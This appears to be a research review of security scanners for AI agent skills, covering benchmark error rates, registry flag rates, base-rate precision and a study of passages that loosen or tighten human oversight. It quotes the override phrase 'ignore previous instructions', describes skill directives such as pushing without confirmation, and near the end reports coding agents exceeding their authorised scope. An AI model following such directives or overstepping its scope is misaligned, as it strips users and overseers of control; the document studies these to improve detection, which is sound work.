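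Part of the problem is that the samples are repetitive. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which supplied two of Yang's seven datasets, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and attributes them to a few large campaigns. Yang and colleagues had 193 left after removing duplicates. A rule that recognises one campaign and little else can score well on such a collection.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined public sources into a collection of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills and trained simple text classifiers on it. When skills from every source appeared in both the training and the test data, the best classifier averaged an F1 of 0.93 over the two classes. On sources it had not seen in training, the average fell to 0.67. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned the style of the sources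 as well as the signs of an attack, and flagged unfamiliar writing as malicious.

Wang and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the collection. Configurations with very few false alarms caught only a small fraction of the malicious skills, and the more sensitive scanner flagged many harmless ones. None of the detectors they tested had both high recall and a low false positive rate on unfamiliar sources.

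### Scanning whole registries

Test datasets contain a far higher share of malicious skills than a registry is likely to hold. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 238,180 different skills from the registries ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. Nobody knows which of these skills are malicious, so the study could not calculate recall or false positive rates, but it could compare how often scanners flagged skills and how often they agreed with each other.

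On ClawHub, OpenClaw's scanner flagged 41.9% of the skills it examined and VirusTotal flagged 36.2%. On skills.sh, the share ranged from 3.8% for Socket's scanner to 13.8% for Gen's. Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by exactly one, and 33 by all five.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the scanners look for different problems. But if they are all meant to judge whether a skill is malicious, at least one is wrong about each skill they disagree on, which is nearly all the flagged ones. The disagreement doesn't show which scanner is wrong.

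Holzbauer and colleagues then checked whether the flagged skills still looked suspicious alongside their GitHub repositories. They drew a random sample of skills that both skill-scanner and a GPT-5.3 review had rated as serious risks. After some downloads failed, they had 2,887 pairs of a skill and its repository. A language model read excerpts from each repository and judged whether its code and documentation fitted the skill. The researchers combined that judgement with facts such as the repository's age and popularity. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

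That figure is a share of flagged pairs, not of all skills, and the other 99.48% were not proven to be false alarms. The model checked whether the repository seemed suspicious, and a careful attacker could give a malicious skill a respectable one, as the researchers acknowledge. Two people checked a random 20 of the repositories by hand. Two repositories had disappeared, and both reviewers judged the other 18 harmless. But if 15% of such repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The study gives good evidence that many flags are false alarms, but it can't show precisely how many.

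A small practitioner audit reached a similar result with a more thorough check of each finding. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector without a model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, most of which their own agents used or might install. They counted a large batch of findings from one rule about bundled software separately, and read all 276 of the other high and critical findings. None revealed anything malicious. Seven correctly described a risky setting or practice, and the other 269 were false positives, often from documentation or test files.

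One team chose to block anything with a high or critical finding. That rule would have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items in its collection, and it stopped 9 of 10 malicious skills the team had written as a test. SkillSpector's own threshold would have let 4 of the 10 through. This is only one collection, and the same people planted the attacks and judged the findings, but it illustrates how blocking a skill for a single serious finding can also block many harmless ones.

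### Scores for maliciousness, not for conduct

All the recall and false positive figures above compare a scanner's verdict with a label for whether the skill is malicious. Researchers assign this label by examining the skill or by constructing the attack themselves. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), the study behind MalWild, defines a malicious skill by what its author built and meant to do. The skill must have a harmful kind of behaviour, such as collecting credentials, and its implementation must show signs of intentional abuse rather than an accidental bug.

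Some labels are more closely linked to behaviour. According to Truong-Le and colleagues, MalSkillBench includes a generated attack only if it produced the expected behaviour when run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. This check helped decide which skills entered the dataset, but it did not test whether scanners could predict the behaviour of other host models. Even if a host model refused every harmful instruction in Yang's 886 malicious skills, skill-vetter's recall would still be 93.0%.

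In 92 cases, skill-vetter recognised malicious instructions but let the skill through because the folder contained no code to carry them out. This was its most common reason for dismissal, and it involved a guess about how agents and users would behave, since either could follow the instructions without code. Under the guidance that Yang and colleagues added, the reviewer must judge such text by what would happen if someone followed it, and must not dismiss an attack because "the receiving agent could ignore it". This makes sense for detecting malicious authors, since an attempted attack counts even if it fails, but it means that the reviewer must disregard how the host model is likely to respond.

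## Can a scanner tell an instruction from a warning against it?

To judge a passage by what would happen if an agent followed it, a scanner has to know what the passage tells the agent to do. This is difficult because a warning against an act usually contains the same words as an instruction to carry it out. For example, skills.sh's *false-positive-prompt-injection*, a test file for a small community scanner called skillvet, is a harmless security guide that contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions" only in a sentence advising developers never to let users do so.

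A scanner can also mistake a description for an instruction. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) traces this problem to an old distinction in philosophy between using words and mentioning them. Someone who replies to a hateful claim may have to repeat it to oppose it, and a program that doesn't distinguish use from mention may classify the reply as hateful.

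Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, measured both kinds of mistake in passages about human oversight of agents. They call a directive "loosening" if it reduces human control over an agent, for example by letting it act without asking or skip a safety check. A "tightening" directive preserves or adds control. Most loosening directives are there for convenience, so the study does not test whether scanners recognise malicious authors.

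### Three questions about each passage

The study's codebook, the written rules for labelling passages, puts three questions in order:

1. Does the passage concern human control over the agent?
2. Does it tell the agent to do something, or only describe something?
3. Does it leave the human with more control or with less?

To decide whether a passage is a directive, the person labelling it can imagine deleting it. If the human would have just as much control over the agent as before, the passage is not a directive. A passage that only describes an oversight mechanism is a mention, so the third question does not apply to it. That question covers a directive's polarity, which is either loosening or tightening.

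Sanko and Tian illustrate the labels with an invented skill, release-helper, which publishes new versions of a program. Its first two steps, running the tests and committing a new version number, contain none of the phrases the researchers searched for. They labelled the other four passages as follows.

| Heading in the skill | Passage | Directive or mention | Effect on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
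| Workflow | Push the tag without confirmation | Directive | Loosens |
| Workflow | Run: npx -y release-it | Directive | Loosens |
| Options | --yes: skip all prompts | Mention | None |
| Never | Push without confirmation | Directive | Tightens |

The words "push" and "without confirmation" appear in both the first and the last row. Under "Workflow" they are an instruction to the agent to publish without asking. Under "Never" they are part of a prohibition, and deleting that line would leave the human with less control. A scanner that reads the last line without its heading cannot detect the prohibition.

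The other two rows show the difference between directives and mentions. In the second row, the skill tells the agent to run a command with -y, which answers the program's confirmation prompt in advance. The --yes in the third row does much the same thing, but the skill only documents it. If one of the workflow steps told the agent to run a command with --yes, that would be a loosening directive.

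### What the scanners caught

The researchers split 1.53 million different English-language skills from public GitHub repositories into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code. They then used 36 phrase patterns to find 1.37 million passages that might concern oversight. Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 of these by hand. In the main sample, weighted to represent all the matched passages, 13.3% loosened oversight, 36.4% tightened it, 11.6% only mentioned it, and the rest were about something else.

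For the scanner test, Sanko and Tian set aside 400 labelled passages, including 61 loosening directives. They ran Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector with and without a model review by GPT-5.4, and counted a passage as flagged if a scanner reported a finding of at least medium severity on its line or quoted it. They also had GPT-5.4 label the passages directly, using the codebook. In the table, precision and recall refer to loosening directives, and a safeguard is a tightening directive.

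| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of flags on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 20% | 82% | 0.33 | 24% |
| skill-scanner, static rules | 14% | 2% | 0.03 | 29% |
| skill-scanner with GPT-5.4 | 39% | 15% | 0.21 | 13% |
| SkillSpector, static rules | 21% | 21% | 0.21 | 29% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 27% | 46% | 0.34 | 23% |
| Either scanner, with GPT-5.4 | 28% | 51% | 0.36 | 23% |
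| GPT-5.4 with the codebook | 71% | 61% | 0.65 | 4% |

Keyword matching had an advantage here because the researchers had used the same list of phrases to find the passages. Even so, it did surprisingly well, performing about as well as the best single scanner. Combining the two scanners raised F1 only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36.

Based on the published rates, SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 caught 28 of the 61 loosening directives and wrongly flagged about 76 other passages. GPT-5.4 with the codebook caught 37 and wrongly flagged about 15. The codebook therefore reduced false alarms much more than it increased the number of directives found.

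On the larger sample of 1,600 passages, skill-scanner's static rules caught 1.6% of the loosening directives, all of which told the agent to ignore previous instructions. SkillSpector's static rules caught 28%. Neither scanner's static rules flagged any instruction to keep going without stopping. In the 400-passage test, the scanners caught at most two of eight such instructions with model review, and neither caught any directive to skip a safeguard, such as committing code with a flag that turns off checks.

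These recall figures apply to directives with fairly recognisable wording. Sanko and Tian checked a separate sample of 249 skills and estimated that their phrase list finds only 32% of all loosening directives (confidence interval 14% to 75%). It missed "no approval needed", for example. The test doesn't show how well any of the methods would do on wordings the list missed.

### Who decided which passages loosen oversight?

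The reference standard comes from one person and one language model. Claude Opus 5.5 independently labelled 1,000 passages, including all 400 in the test set, and Sanko settled every disagreement. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Sanko and the model reached a kappa of 0.82 on the test set when labeling passages as loosening, tightening or neither, and 0.92 on polarity for the passages both labeled as directives. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. For example, if two coders agreed on 90% of passages and chance alone would have given 45%, kappa would be 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

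In an earlier round, before the codebook contained the three questions, kappa for the overall label was 0.67. Most disagreements arose because one coder had treated an ordinary engineering instruction or the documentation of a flag as an oversight directive. Kappa for polarity was already 0.86, so the coders, too, had more trouble identifying oversight directives than judging their polarity.

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, since both coders worked from the same codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two models that used one codebook to classify texts about claiming and sharing credit. The first model mislabeled 12 credit-sharing texts as credit-claiming, and the second made the same mistake on eight of them. The study attributes the repeated errors to something the models shared, either the codebook or the reference labels.

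Sanko and Tian didn't test Claude Opus 5.5 as a detector because it had helped produce the labels. GPT-5.4 could still benefit if it interprets ambiguous passages much as Claude does and Sanko sometimes deferred to Claude's interpretation. We can't tell from the study how large that effect is, and a second human coder would have helped. But the effect seems unlikely to account for a gap as large as 0.34 to 0.65.

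### Why safeguards set off warnings

A safeguard usually names the act it forbids. SkillSpector's rule for excessive agency (an agent having more freedom to act than it should) matches "do not auto-approve" and "never overwrite silently" as well as their opposites, because its pattern includes the dangerous act but doesn't account for the negation.

Exempting lines that contain "never" would not work. The safeguard in release-helper has that word only in its heading, and "never stop to ask for confirmation" contains it but loosens oversight. A scanner needs to determine what the negation applies to, which may require reading several lines. Safeguards also outnumber loosening directives by 2.7 to 1 among the passages that matched the researchers' phrases, so a rule that only occasionally misreads them will still produce many false alarms.

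Model review reduced the share of flags that fell on safeguards from 29% to 13% for skill-scanner and from 29% to 23% for SkillSpector. But both scanners flagged more passages overall, so the rates imply that the number of flagged safeguards rose from two to three for skill-scanner and from about 18 to about 24 for SkillSpector.

Some of these flags may have been reasonable, because the study counts any finding of medium severity or higher on a line, whatever its subject. If a line tells the agent never to overwrite a file silently and also contains an unsafe command, a scanner that reports the command is counted as flagging a safeguard. The shares of 13% to 29% could therefore overstate how often scanners misclassify a warning as an instruction, although the examples from SkillSpector's rule are clear mistakes.

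The scanners also have a more frequent problem than polarity, which is flagging passages that are neither loosening directives nor safeguards. Half of SkillSpector's flags with GPT-5.4 fell on such passages, including mentions such as the entry for --yes, while 27% fell on loosening directives and 23% on safeguards. Most of the false alarms that Yang and colleagues give as examples also had causes other than polarity. They advise developers to check that flagged text exhibits the suspected behaviour and doesn't merely match a pattern.

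Programs trained to detect prompt injection have similar trouble. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Training detectors on additional harmless prompts that resembled attacks almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style, but many remained on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts to be difficult, so the false alarm rate in ordinary use may be much lower.

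A flag on a safeguard is especially misleading as a prediction of behaviour. If the host model follows "never push without confirmation", it will ask before pushing, but someone reading the flag would expect it to push without asking. Such flags also give skill authors a reason to delete safeguards, because findings count against a skill in SkillSpector's score and removing the flagged text could improve it.

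### Is the question or the model at fault?

Sanko and Tian conclude that the question given to the model limits the scanners, not the model itself. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.21 in skill-scanner, 0.34 in SkillSpector and 0.65 with the codebook. A model that couldn't tell an instruction from a warning against it would not score so well with the codebook, so GPT-5.4 evidently has an ability that the scanners aren't using.

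*LPG* (2026) also supports the view that the question matters. It tested three models that check text against a written policy. Without the policy, their accuracy fell by 12 to 20 percentage points and they called almost everything safe.

Sanko and Tian's two set-ups differed in the task as well as the question. Inside a scanner, GPT-5.4 had to find the relevant line in a whole skill and judge it serious enough to report. The codebook task was easier, because the model only had to choose a label for a passage that the researchers had already picked out, shown with its heading and neighbouring lines. A fairer test would put the oversight question into a scanner's own prompt and leave everything else the same, and the result might well be below 0.65.

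The choice of model also matters. GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper model, had an F1 of 0.56 with the same codebook, although the difference could partly be chance because there were only 61 loosening directives. Models can also fail to apply the rules they receive. In another part of its experiment, *LPG* removed only the rule that a text had violated, so that the correct answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its answer in 64% of cases, but DynaGuard-8B, a model trained for policy checks, did so in only 36%.

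In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) went further by attaching the definitions in political-science codebooks to the wrong labels. Depending on the dataset, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for 3% to 13% of texts and the labels' original meanings for 21% to 56%. Giving Llama-3.3-70B the correct codebook instead of just the label names raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.70 on reports of political violence but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.65 on reports of protests. These models are smaller than GPT-5.4 and the texts are quite different, but the results are a reason to doubt that a better codebook would help every reviewing model.

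Recent models can still misread negation. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model may answer "Madrid". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that models gave the same answer as they had without the negation in 37% to 71% of cases. Recalling a fact is a different task from labelling a passage, though, and GPT-5.4 with the codebook put only 4% of its flags on safeguards. Negation was therefore probably not its main difficulty here, but another reviewing model might do worse.

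The small test set also limits the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 48% to 72% for GPT-5.4 with the codebook and 34% to 58% for SkillSpector with the same model. These ranges overlap, so the codebook might not find more loosening directives in a larger test. The gap in precision, 71% against 27%, is too wide to attribute to the small sample. The test therefore provides good evidence that an oversight-specific question produces fewer false alarms, but weaker evidence that it finds more directives.

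### Were the scanners built for this task?

The scanners' developers could object that their tools look for attacks, and that an instruction to skip a confirmation isn't one. This defence is fair for skill-scanner because, according to Cisco, a high-severity finding means strong indicators of malicious intent or dangerous capability, and a medium one means a suspicious pattern that warrants investigation. A line that lets a test loop run uninterrupted may be neither, so failing to flag it would be an error in Sanko and Tian's test but not in a test of malware detection.

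The defence is weaker for SkillSpector. The tool has a rule about decisions made without a human, and it also lists --force, a flag that overrides a program's normal checks, under tool misuse. NVIDIA says the tool looks for skills that steer an agent toward unsafe behaviour while appearing harmless at the file level. In the ClawHub data that Koc and colleagues analysed, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that the registry classified as suspicious but only 6.8% of those it classified as malicious. The registry's reviewing model receives SkillSpector's results, which may inflate the first figure, but the tool clearly does more than look for malware.

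A scanner's focus on malice can explain why it misses directives that loosen oversight, but it doesn't justify treating a safeguard as a threat. Sanko and Tian recommend that scanners add a separate oversight check, and that a flagged loosening directive lead to a review rather than a verdict. The check would have to report individual lines, because SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged most skills in the test whether the labelled line loosened oversight (90%), tightened it (79%) or did neither (85%).

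### A correct label is still about the text

Sanko and Tian measured only the wording of skills. They leave to later research whether agents follow oversight directives, and whether limiting a directive to certain conditions changes what agents do. About 70% of the directives that loosened oversight in their main sample had no such limit.

A host model may also read a passage differently from the people who labelled it. The SKILL.md file of one content-scanning skill quotes attack phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" as examples for users, so the codebook classes them as mentions, not directives. ClawHub's review of the skill considered the quotations normal for a detection tool but warned that an agent which automatically follows the text of SKILL.md might take them as instructions.

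Release-helper presents a different problem because its instructions conflict. Step 3 of its workflow is to push the tag without confirmation, and its list of prohibitions includes pushing without confirmation. The labels on both lines are correct, but the host model receives both lines and can't obey both at step 3.

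## How much does a flag tell when malicious skills are rare?

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on a collection of skills, 60% of which were malicious. Malicious skills are far rarer in a public registry, so a flag there is much weaker evidence that a skill is malicious. When Cisco's skill-scanner used Qwen3.6 for its model review, 89% of the skills it blocked in the test were malicious. With the same error rates, that share could be below 1% in a public registry.

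### From error rates to precision

Precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, depends on recall (r), the false positive rate (f) and the base rate (p). Malicious skills that the scanner flags make up r × p of everything it scans, and harmless skills that it flags make up f × (1 − p). Therefore:

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

*Do Not Mention This to the User* reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380 from two registries, a base rate of 0.16%. The true rate is probably higher, because the team ran only the 4,287 skills that matched a suspicious pattern and classified the other 94,093 as likely benign without running them.

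At that base rate, 100,000 skills include 160 malicious ones and 99,840 harmless ones. The table applies the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured for two scanners with Qwen3.6, then repeats the calculation for a base rate of 5%.

| Scanner | Base rate | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner (recall 95.1%, false positive rate 17.8%) | 0.16% | 152 | 17,800 | 0.8% |
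| skill-vetter (recall 93.0%, false positive rate 6.3%) | 0.16% | 149 | 6,300 | 2.3% |
| skill-scanner | 5% | 4,755 | 16,900 | 22% |
| skill-vetter | 5% | 4,650 | 6,000 | 44% |

At the lower base rate, a reviewer spending ten minutes on each skill-scanner flag would need about 3,000 hours to find the 152 malicious skills.

A base rate of 5% is plausible. In February 2026, Koi's first audit of ClawHub found that 12% of skills were malicious. By the end of May, ClawHub's automated review classified only 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious, or 0.3%, according to Koc and colleagues. The two counts used different methods, but a registry's base rate can also change quickly as attackers upload skills and moderators remove them. That would change a scanner's precision even if the scanner stayed the same.

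A clean result should reassure a user more than a flag should alarm them. At a base rate of 0.16%, about 1 skill in 625 is malicious, but among the skills that skill-vetter doesn't flag, only about 1 in 8,400 is.

### Do the test rates hold in a registry?

These calculations assume that a scanner makes errors at the same rates in a registry as in the test. SkillSpector evidently doesn't, since it advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills in a later crawl by Yang and colleagues. Even if 5% of those skills were malicious and SkillSpector caught all of them, it would have flagged about 43% of the others, compared with a false positive rate of 7.0% to 22.2% in the test, depending on the configuration.

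AI-Infra-Guard shows a similar gap. It reported a finding of high severity or above for 28.0% of ClawHub skills, and one such finding is enough to block a skill under the researchers' cut-off. But in the test, it blocked at most 13.6% of harmless skills.

The test may have been easier than scanning a registry, because it left out risky skills and skills of unclear intent, and a registry contains both. ClawHub may also run different versions of the scanners, or different reviewing models, than the test did.

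Precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the share of skills flagged, because at best every malicious skill is among those flagged. This ceiling doesn't depend on any test. For SkillSpector's advice on ClawHub, it is 0.16% / 45.8%, or about 0.35%. With a base rate of 5%, it would be about 11%.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* reports that detectors using only static analysis had a precision of at most 1.1% on its registry data.

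### How far should a flag change someone's mind?

Precision mixes the scanner's performance with the rarity of malicious skills. The likelihood ratio separates the two:

likelihood ratio = recall / false positive rate

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the scanner is to flag a malicious skill than a harmless one. If p is the base rate of malicious skills, multiplying the odds p / (1 − p) by this ratio gives the odds that a flagged skill is malicious.

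For skill-vetter, the ratio is 93.0 / 6.3, or about 14.8. A base rate of 0.16% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 624. Multiplying by 14.8 gives odds of about 1 to 42, which is the 2.3% in the table. The ratio for skill-scanner is only 5.3, despite its higher recall, because it flags harmless skills nearly three times as often as skill-vetter does.

At this base rate, a scanner would need a likelihood ratio of 624 for a flagged skill to have an even chance of being malicious. With a recall of 93%, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.15%. A test on a few hundred harmless skills can't establish a rate that low. ClawHub's static engine blocked none of the 591 harmless skills in Yang's test, but a scanner with a true false positive rate of 0.5% would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none of them.

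The likelihood ratio also depends on what the flag is taken as evidence of. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two annotators examined 180 skills without seeing the scanner results and decided whether each skill raised a concern that warranted human review. This standard is much broader than malice, and the published rates imply that about 39% of the skills in the pool met it.

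| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner based on a language model | 61.1% | 18.7% | 3.3 | 67% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 4.6% | 4.7 | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 1.6 | 51% |

All three ratios are lower than skill-scanner's 5.3 for malice, yet precision is at least 51% because skills that warrant review are common. A warning that a skill warrants review can therefore be right much more often than a warning that it is malicious. The rates apply only to the 276 skills that the researchers could match exactly to archived files, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

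A flag can also carry almost no information. In Sanko and Tian's oversight test, SkillSpector with model review flagged 90% of skills with a passage that loosened oversight, 79% with one that tightened it and 85% with neither. The likelihood ratio for loosening is 90 / 79, or 1.14, against skills with a tightening passage and 90 / 85, or 1.06, against skills with neither. About 15% of the passages in the test loosened oversight. A flag would raise the chance of a loosening passage to only 16% or 17%.

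The same scanner is more informative about individual lines than about whole skills. Based on the rates Sanko and Tian published, it flagged 46% of loosening directives and about 22% of other passages, for a likelihood ratio of about 2. GPT-5.4 with the researchers' codebook had a ratio of about 14. Someone who wants to know whether a skill loosens oversight should therefore look at which line the scanner flagged and give little weight to whether it flagged the skill at all.

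### When is the risk high enough to block?

A skill with a 2.3% chance of being malicious may or may not be worth installing, depending on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that the skill is malicious, given the scan result. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × the cost of a false alarm, and allowing it has an expected cost of P × the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when:

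P > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a hobbyist runs an agent on an old laptop that holds nothing valuable. Giving up a harmless skill would cost $20 worth of time to find a substitute, while installing a malicious one would cost $400 in cleaning up the laptop and replacing passwords. Rejecting a skill is then worthwhile if the probability that it is malicious is above the threshold of 20 / 420, or 4.8%.

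A bank might spend $500 replacing a harmless skill it had blocked, but lose $1 million if a malicious one got in. Its threshold is about 0.05%, which is below the base rate of 0.16%, so the bank shouldn't install any skill without checking it first. The next table uses skill-vetter's error rates from Yang's test.

| Situation | Chance of malice | Hobbyist (threshold 4.8%) | Bank (threshold 0.05%) |
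|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 0.16%, flagged | 2.3% | Install | Block |
| Base rate 0.16%, not flagged | 0.01% | Install | Install |
| Base rate 5%, flagged | 44% | Block | Block |
| Base rate 5%, not flagged | 0.4% | Install | Block |

When malicious skills are rare, the hobbyist can ignore the scanner, because even a flagged skill's probability of being malicious is below the hobbyist's threshold for blocking. The bank benefits from the scanner mainly because a clean result lets it install skills it would otherwise have to refuse. In a registry where 5% of skills are malicious, the scanner changes the hobbyist's decision, but the bank should block every skill, including those with a clean result.

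Whether the bank can rely on a clean result depends heavily on the scanner's recall. On SkillSafetyBench, skill-vetter caught only about 29% of malicious skills. At that recall, with the other figures unchanged, an unflagged skill would have a 0.12% chance of being malicious, so the bank should block it.

The harm from a miss also depends on what happens after installation. If the bank's host model and harness would stop half of the attacks, a miss would do half as much harm on average, and the threshold would rise to about 0.1%. A scanner's findings don't provide an estimate of the share of attacks that would be stopped.

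### Does it help to combine scanners?

A second scanner might supply the evidence that the first one lacks. Koc and colleagues studied how often VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector agreed on the 67,453 skills in their ClawHub snapshot. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. In any pair of scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that at least one of them flagged. Cohen's kappa was between 0.045 and 0.082, so agreement was only slightly better than chance.

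Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different risks. VirusTotal checks for known malware and addresses with a bad reputation, static analysis for dangerous code and exposed secrets, and SkillSpector for excessive authority and undisclosed behaviour. One skill in the snapshot, scald/granola, openly copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the user's login session. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but the registry classified it as clean. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the score describes the access a user accepts.

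This explanation is plausible, but the overlap is low partly because SkillSpector flagged far more skills than static analysis did (32,856 versus 4,434). Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged, the overlap would have been only 13.5%, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.14. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so the two are more closely related than the 10.4% overlap suggests.

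The gap between VirusTotal and SkillSpector on malicious skills is also weaker evidence for different risk surfaces than it looks. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that the registry classified as malicious, and SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. But 192 of the 206 had no SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector flagged all 14 that did. Its low figure therefore reflects missing results and can't show that the tool overlooks malware.

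Xiong and Zhang argue that weak overlap alone doesn't establish that scanners complement each other. Each may simply make its own mistakes.

A registry that combines scanners also has to choose a rule for blocking skills. If it blocks a skill when any scanner flags it, recall is at least as high as the best single scanner's, and the false positive rate is at least as high as the worst single scanner's. If it blocks a skill only when all scanners flag it, recall and the false positive rate are each no higher than the lowest rate for any single scanner. The next table applies several rules to the snapshot, using the registry's own malicious verdicts as a rough standard. The upper limits in the table follow from the published totals.

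| Rule | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Malicious verdicts among them, of 206 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal flags | 5,225 | 7.7% | 150 |
| Any scanner flags | 35,600 | 52.8% | 156 |
| At least two flag | 6,447 | 9.6% | At most 34 |
| All three flag | 468 | 0.7% | At most 14 |

The "any" rule flags 30,375 more skills than VirusTotal alone, but only six of those have malicious verdicts. The "all" rule removes nearly all the flags, but it misses at least 192 of the 206 malicious skills, because a skill without a SkillSpector result can't have three flags. Even among the 468 skills that all three scanners flagged, at most 3% had a malicious verdict.

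These counts aren't a fair test of the scanners. A language model assigned the verdicts after seeing the scanner results, which probably favours VirusTotal. SkillSpector also didn't examine some of the skills, and it might have contributed more if it had.

Human labels lead to a similar conclusion about the "any" rule. The rates that Xiong and Zhang published imply that at least one of their three scanners flagged about 65% of the skills that warranted review and about 31% of the others. The scanner based on a language model flagged 61% and 19% on its own. Adding the other two raised recall by four percentage points but lowered the likelihood ratio from 3.3 to about 2.1. Among the skills that no scanner flagged, 24% warranted review.

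Unanimous flags could be much stronger evidence if the scanners made their mistakes independently. The likelihood ratios in that study would then multiply to about 25, although requiring every scanner to flag a skill would catch only about 3% of the skills that warranted review. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because several scanners react to the same ordinary behaviour, such as logging in to a service.

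The "any" rule also inflates flag rates when people apply it to groups of skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), the workshop version of their registry study, reports that at least one scanner had flagged 19.3% of the skills on skills.sh, but 45.9% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with heavily installed skills, the share was 61.4%. Likewise, a user who installs ten harmless skills has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming a false positive rate of 6.3% and independent errors.

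Using checks in sequence can work better than counting votes. *Do Not Mention This to the User* first searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which narrowed them to 4,287. It then ran those in isolated containers, where 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. If there were no others, the share of malicious skills rose from 0.16% to 3.7% after the first stage and 21% after the second. The second stage could add so much because it recorded what the skills did when they ran, which the pattern search could not observe.

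## Does an agent do what a document tells it to do?

An agent often deviates from the instructions in its documents. It may leave a skill unopened, skip a step it has read, or take an action that the skill doesn't mention. A scanner that reads only the text can therefore predict actions the agent never takes and miss some that it does take.

The most direct measurements date from September 2026. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) had an agent follow real skills and compared its commands with the documents. Both work for Pheo, which sells a gate, a program that checks each action an agent is about to take and can stop it. Their conclusion that scanning needs a runtime control alongside it favours their employer's product. They disclose this interest, and they released their test code and every command the agent issued. Outsiders can rerun the gate but can't read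 its classification rules, which are proprietary.

### Documented commands and executed commands

For the first measurement, Taneja and Weber chose 40 ClawHub skills from different publishers. The registry's three scanners and its final review had rated all of them clean. The researchers gave each skill to an agent with Claude Sonnet 5 as its host model and ran its commands in an isolated container. One skill crashed the harness, which left 39 skills and 144 commands.

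They compared each command with the code blocks in the skill's SKILL.md, by exact text and by type of action. The gate sorts actions into 33 types, such as reading credentials, deleting data or running code fetched from the internet. Commands that fit none of the specific types go into a catch-all for ordinary shell commands.

| Relation to the document's code blocks | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
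| Same text | 2 | 1.4% |
| Different text, same type of action | 92 | 63.9% |
| Type of action absent from every code block | 50 | 34.7% |

The agent rarely copied a command from the document word for word. It adapted commands by adding options, splitting one documented step into three, or checking that a programming language was installed before using it to install something. A security tool that allowed only exact copies would have rejected 98.6% of what the agent ran. Most scanners don't depend on an exact match, though. A warning that a skill installs software from the internet is still correct if the agent adds an option to the command.

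The 34.7% figure matters more for scanners, but it is easy to overinterpret. All 50 of those commands fell into the catch-all type. The researchers had selected documents with at least one more specific type of action, so a skill's only code block might be an installer. In that case, even a command that lists the files in a folder would count as a type absent from the document. The comparison also ignored prose, so it would have missed a sentence in the document that asked for such a command. The 50 commands came from 14 of the 39 skills.

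Taneja and Weber also point out that the agent never took an action of a more severe type than its document contained. A reviewer who assumed the agent would take the most severe action in each document would not have underestimated the severity of what it did. But with only 39 skills, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no such case even if the true rate were 7% per skill. The gate also checks commands one at a time, so it can miss an effect that several commands have together. If a document already tells the agent to run code from the internet, the agent can do little that would count as more severe.

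### Actions that nobody requested

Tests of coding agents provide clearer evidence that agents go beyond their instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) tested four agent products on 500 harmless tasks and checked whether they did anything outside the authorised scope. In one comparison, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exceeded its scope in 17.1% of runs when the tasks came without a statement of what the user had authorised, and never when the same tasks included one.

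Removing a sentence therefore changed what the agent did, even though the remaining text contained no harmful request. A scanner rule that matches dangerous wording can't detect that a limit is missing.

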